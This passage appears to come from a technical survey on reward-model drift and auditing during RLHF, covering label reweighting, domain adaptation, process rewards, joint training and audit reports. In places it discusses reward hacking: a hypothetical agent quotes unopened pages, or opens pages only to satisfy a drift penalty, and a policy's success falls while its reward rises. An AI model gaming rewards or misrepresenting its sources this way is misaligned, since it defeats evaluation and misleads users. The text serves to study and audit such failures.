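Version 12's win rate reached 70.7% on user prompts but fell to 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day trial, one measure of user engagement barely changed (+0.05%) and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and treated a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the ceiling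 and engagement rose again. The case shows how a developer can use outcomes, and not just noise, to set a threshold, although this ceiling is based on a single failure and engagement is not the same as quality.

Frequent relabelling does not guarantee a stable run. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which alternates between updating the reward model and the policy using simulated choices, reports that earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after some number of batches. Fresh labels can also be unbalanced. If 90% of the answers to an easy prompt are correct, a reward model learns little from the rare mistakes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) weights each correct answer to such a prompt by 0.1 and each incorrect answer by 0.9, so that both groups count equally.

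The order of updates also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its scoring model on current outputs that have human feedback before using it to score the rest. Auditing and updating the reward model costs money throughout training, and Liu and colleagues list annotation and long-term maintenance among the main costs of using reward models.

### Reweighting the old labels

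Ackermann and colleagues try to repair the reward model without new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, addresses the gap that more data from the same source cannot close. Let L_π(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs from the current policy, and let θ* be the weights that minimize it. Ordinary training approaches the weights that best fit pairs from the original source rather than θ*, so it gives an inconsistent estimate of θ*.

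A simplified example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 tokens and shorter ones beyond that, but a reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If nearly all the answers in its training data are under 300 tokens, "longer is better" fits the data best, even though "shorter is better" is correct for a policy that writes 400 to 800 tokens.

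The correction gives each old pair a weight equal to its density ratio:

L_π(θ) = E_μ[w · loss(θ)], where w = π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) / (μ(y⁺ | x) · μ(y⁻ | x))

In the example, the few source pairs with long answers would gain enough weight to reverse the rule.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) links such weights to the way training with a KL penalty tilts the policy exponentially towards high scores. The highest-scoring responses therefore get the largest weights, and these responses are often the rarest in the data.

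Ackermann and colleagues' error bound shows the cost. If θ̃ denotes the weights fitted to N reweighted pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

Here W is the largest weight a pair can have, C is the largest possible loss, and R_N measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels on N pairs. For N = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 2 (chosen for illustration), the last term is 0.017 when W = 1 but 1.7 when W = 100. Guessing 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69, so the bound is useless when W = 100.

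In practice they flatten the weights, replacing the ratio π/μ for a pair with

(π / (0.9μ + 0.1π))^0.001

The mixture in the denominator caps the ratio at 10, and raising the ratio to a small power lowers that cap to 1.002. A pair that is e^100 times less likely under the current policy than under the source still gets a weight of about 0.9. After every 100,000 training samples, the reward model is retrained, the value estimates are reset, and the KL penalty is measured from the latest policy instead of the initial one.

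Besides the summarisation result already described, the paper reports tests of other models, with one run each. The table shows how often the gold reward model rated the policy's response higher than a reference.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
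| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For the 1-billion-parameter policy, the whole procedure took 653 minutes instead of 549.

The gains are consistent, but reweighting may not be the main reason for them. In the comparison that isolated the parts, adding one round of reweighting to the changed KL penalty raised the win rate only from 67.5% to 68.6%. In another test, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with the flattening power and showed no clear trend, so the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance. A small effect would not be surprising with weights this flat.

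Reweighting also can't help where the data have no examples, because the weights only multiply the losses of recorded pairs. If no source answer in the length example exceeded 300 tokens, no choice of weights could reverse the rule. The quotations from unopened pages in the invented run present the same problem. The effective sample size can't reveal these missing responses either, since it is also computed only from recorded pairs.

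The method also does not correct wrong labels, and it may amplify them. In Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the policy learned to imitate the 500 mislabelled grids ending in 7, so reweighting towards the policy would have given the wrong labels more influence.

### Adapting the reward model without labels

DIAL, the method with which Wu and Choudhury made a reward model's internal vectors similar across domains, needs labelled pairs from the old domain but only unlabelled responses from the new one. A small network called a critic takes the reward model's internal vector for a response and outputs a number d. Two parts of the system train against each other:

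min_θ max_ψ E_old[d(x, y)] − E_new[d(x, y)]

Training adjusts the critic's weights ψ to widen the difference between the domains and the language model's weights θ to narrow it. A penalty limits how steeply d can vary, so the largest difference the critic can achieve is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. Meanwhile, the scoring layer keeps learning from the old labels.

The method raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% on the transfer from tidied-up forum posts to the noisy originals. With ten labelled pairs from a safety dataset, it raised accuracy on the remaining pairs from 84.5% to 92.0%. On the transfer to student essays, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but two simpler methods without a critic did equally well.

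These domains were fixed, whereas a policy's outputs keep shifting during training toward responses that score highly. If developers used DIAL on the invented run, the old domain would contain no quotations from unopened pages and the new one would contain many. To make the two domains indistinguishable, the language model would have to discard whatever separates an opened page from an unopened one, but the reward model needs that information to penalise quoting unopened pages.

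*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's current hidden states into the reward model to help it track shifts in the policy's outputs. It reports better results with little extra computation. However, the hidden states describe the policy's responses but contain no human judgement of them.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves before the next batch of data. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, does this in a method called AgentPRM. In each round, the current policy attempts a set of tasks thousands of times. The target score for a step is the average final result of the recorded attempts that passed through it, so people don't have to label steps. A process reward model learns these targets, and the policy then trains against it with a penalty on the KL divergence from the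 previous policy:

maximise E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁)

Q(s, a) is the predicted result of taking action a after history s. The penalty uses πᵢ₋₁ as its reference because that policy produced the reward model's training data, so the KL divergence directly measures drift from that data.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Fresh data and the penalty changed together, so these figures do not show how much the penalty contributed.

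Choudhury also saw the limits of the approach. In one longer run, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the process reward kept rising. An ensemble of reward models trained on different parts of the data did not detect the decline, because all their scores rose.

### Training the reward model and the policy together

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update both models at every step. Their reward model is a language model that judges each step of a trace m times, giving +1 or −1 each time. The policy's reward for step i combines these verdicts Sᵢⱼ with the final outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure:

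Rᵢ = O + (1/m) · Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

The reward model in turn receives Rᵢ · Sᵢⱼ for each verdict. Suppose two of three verdicts on a step are positive. If the task succeeds, Rᵢ is 1.33, and training reinforces the positive verdicts. If it fails, Rᵢ is −0.67, and training reinforces the negative one. The average verdict lies between −1 and 1, so it can bring Rᵢ to zero but can't give it the opposite sign from the outcome. Training therefore depends on the outcome check, and the method suits only tasks that have one.

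On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the policy's success rate rose from 44.9% to 59.3% with a fixed reward model, and to 61.8% when the reward model also learned. Adjusting task difficulty raised it to 63.6%. For an agent that operates a computer, the corresponding figures were 16.1%, 19.8%, 20.0% and 21.3%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward model's accuracy at judging steps also rose, from 47.0% to 52.4% on ALFWorld before the task adjustments.

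Joint training complicates an audit because the reference changes at every update. The auditor has to save the traces used to train each version of the reward model and compare the policy's outputs with the matching set.

### When a drift measure becomes a training penalty

Some methods, such as behaviour-supported policy optimisation and the distance penalty on InfoRM, put a drift measure into the training objective. This may improve the policy, but the measure is then no longer an independent check, because training can lower it in ways that leave the reward model's errors in place.

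If the developers of the invented agent penalise unseen transitions, the agent could learn to open a page before quoting from it but ignore its contents. Every transition would then be familiar, but the quotations would be no better. The 4% rate of unseen transitions before the penalty led the auditor to a real fault, but a rate of zero afterwards would be evidence only that the penalty had worked.

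Selecting checkpoints by drift has a milder version of the same effect. If developers save 50 checkpoints and release the one with the lowest drift, its low reading is partly due to luck, so the auditor should measure it again on new prompts. It also helps to keep at least one measure out of training. Nie and colleagues trained with a reward model that scores single responses and added a second model, which compares two responses, to evaluate the results. Both models learned from the same preference data, so fresh human labels are a safer check.

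### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the measurements from the report, which calls for:

- the version of the reward training data, the number of pairs and distinct prompts, and the models that wrote the responses
- the policy checkpoint, the base models of the policy and the reward model, and the sampling settings
- each measure's definition, noise limit, value for the initial policy and current value, with an interval
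- the number of comparisons and the correction for them
- the number and source of fresh labels, the method of choosing responses, and the accuracy in each group
- any measure that also served in training or in choosing a checkpoint
- the decision, and the rule that the auditor had set before the run

Where an answer key exists, the report can also include the average gap between reward and actual correctness, and how well the reward ranks answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports both measures for its policy's own samples. Its calibrated judge scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time.

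The report should also say how large a change the audit could have missed. With 500 prompts, a habit that never appears in the sample could still affect up to 0.6% of prompts. For step 300 of the invented run, it is better to report that the reward model was right on 73% of 100 pairs with long traces, with a 95% interval of 64% to 82%, than to say that "the policy is within the support", which would claim too much.
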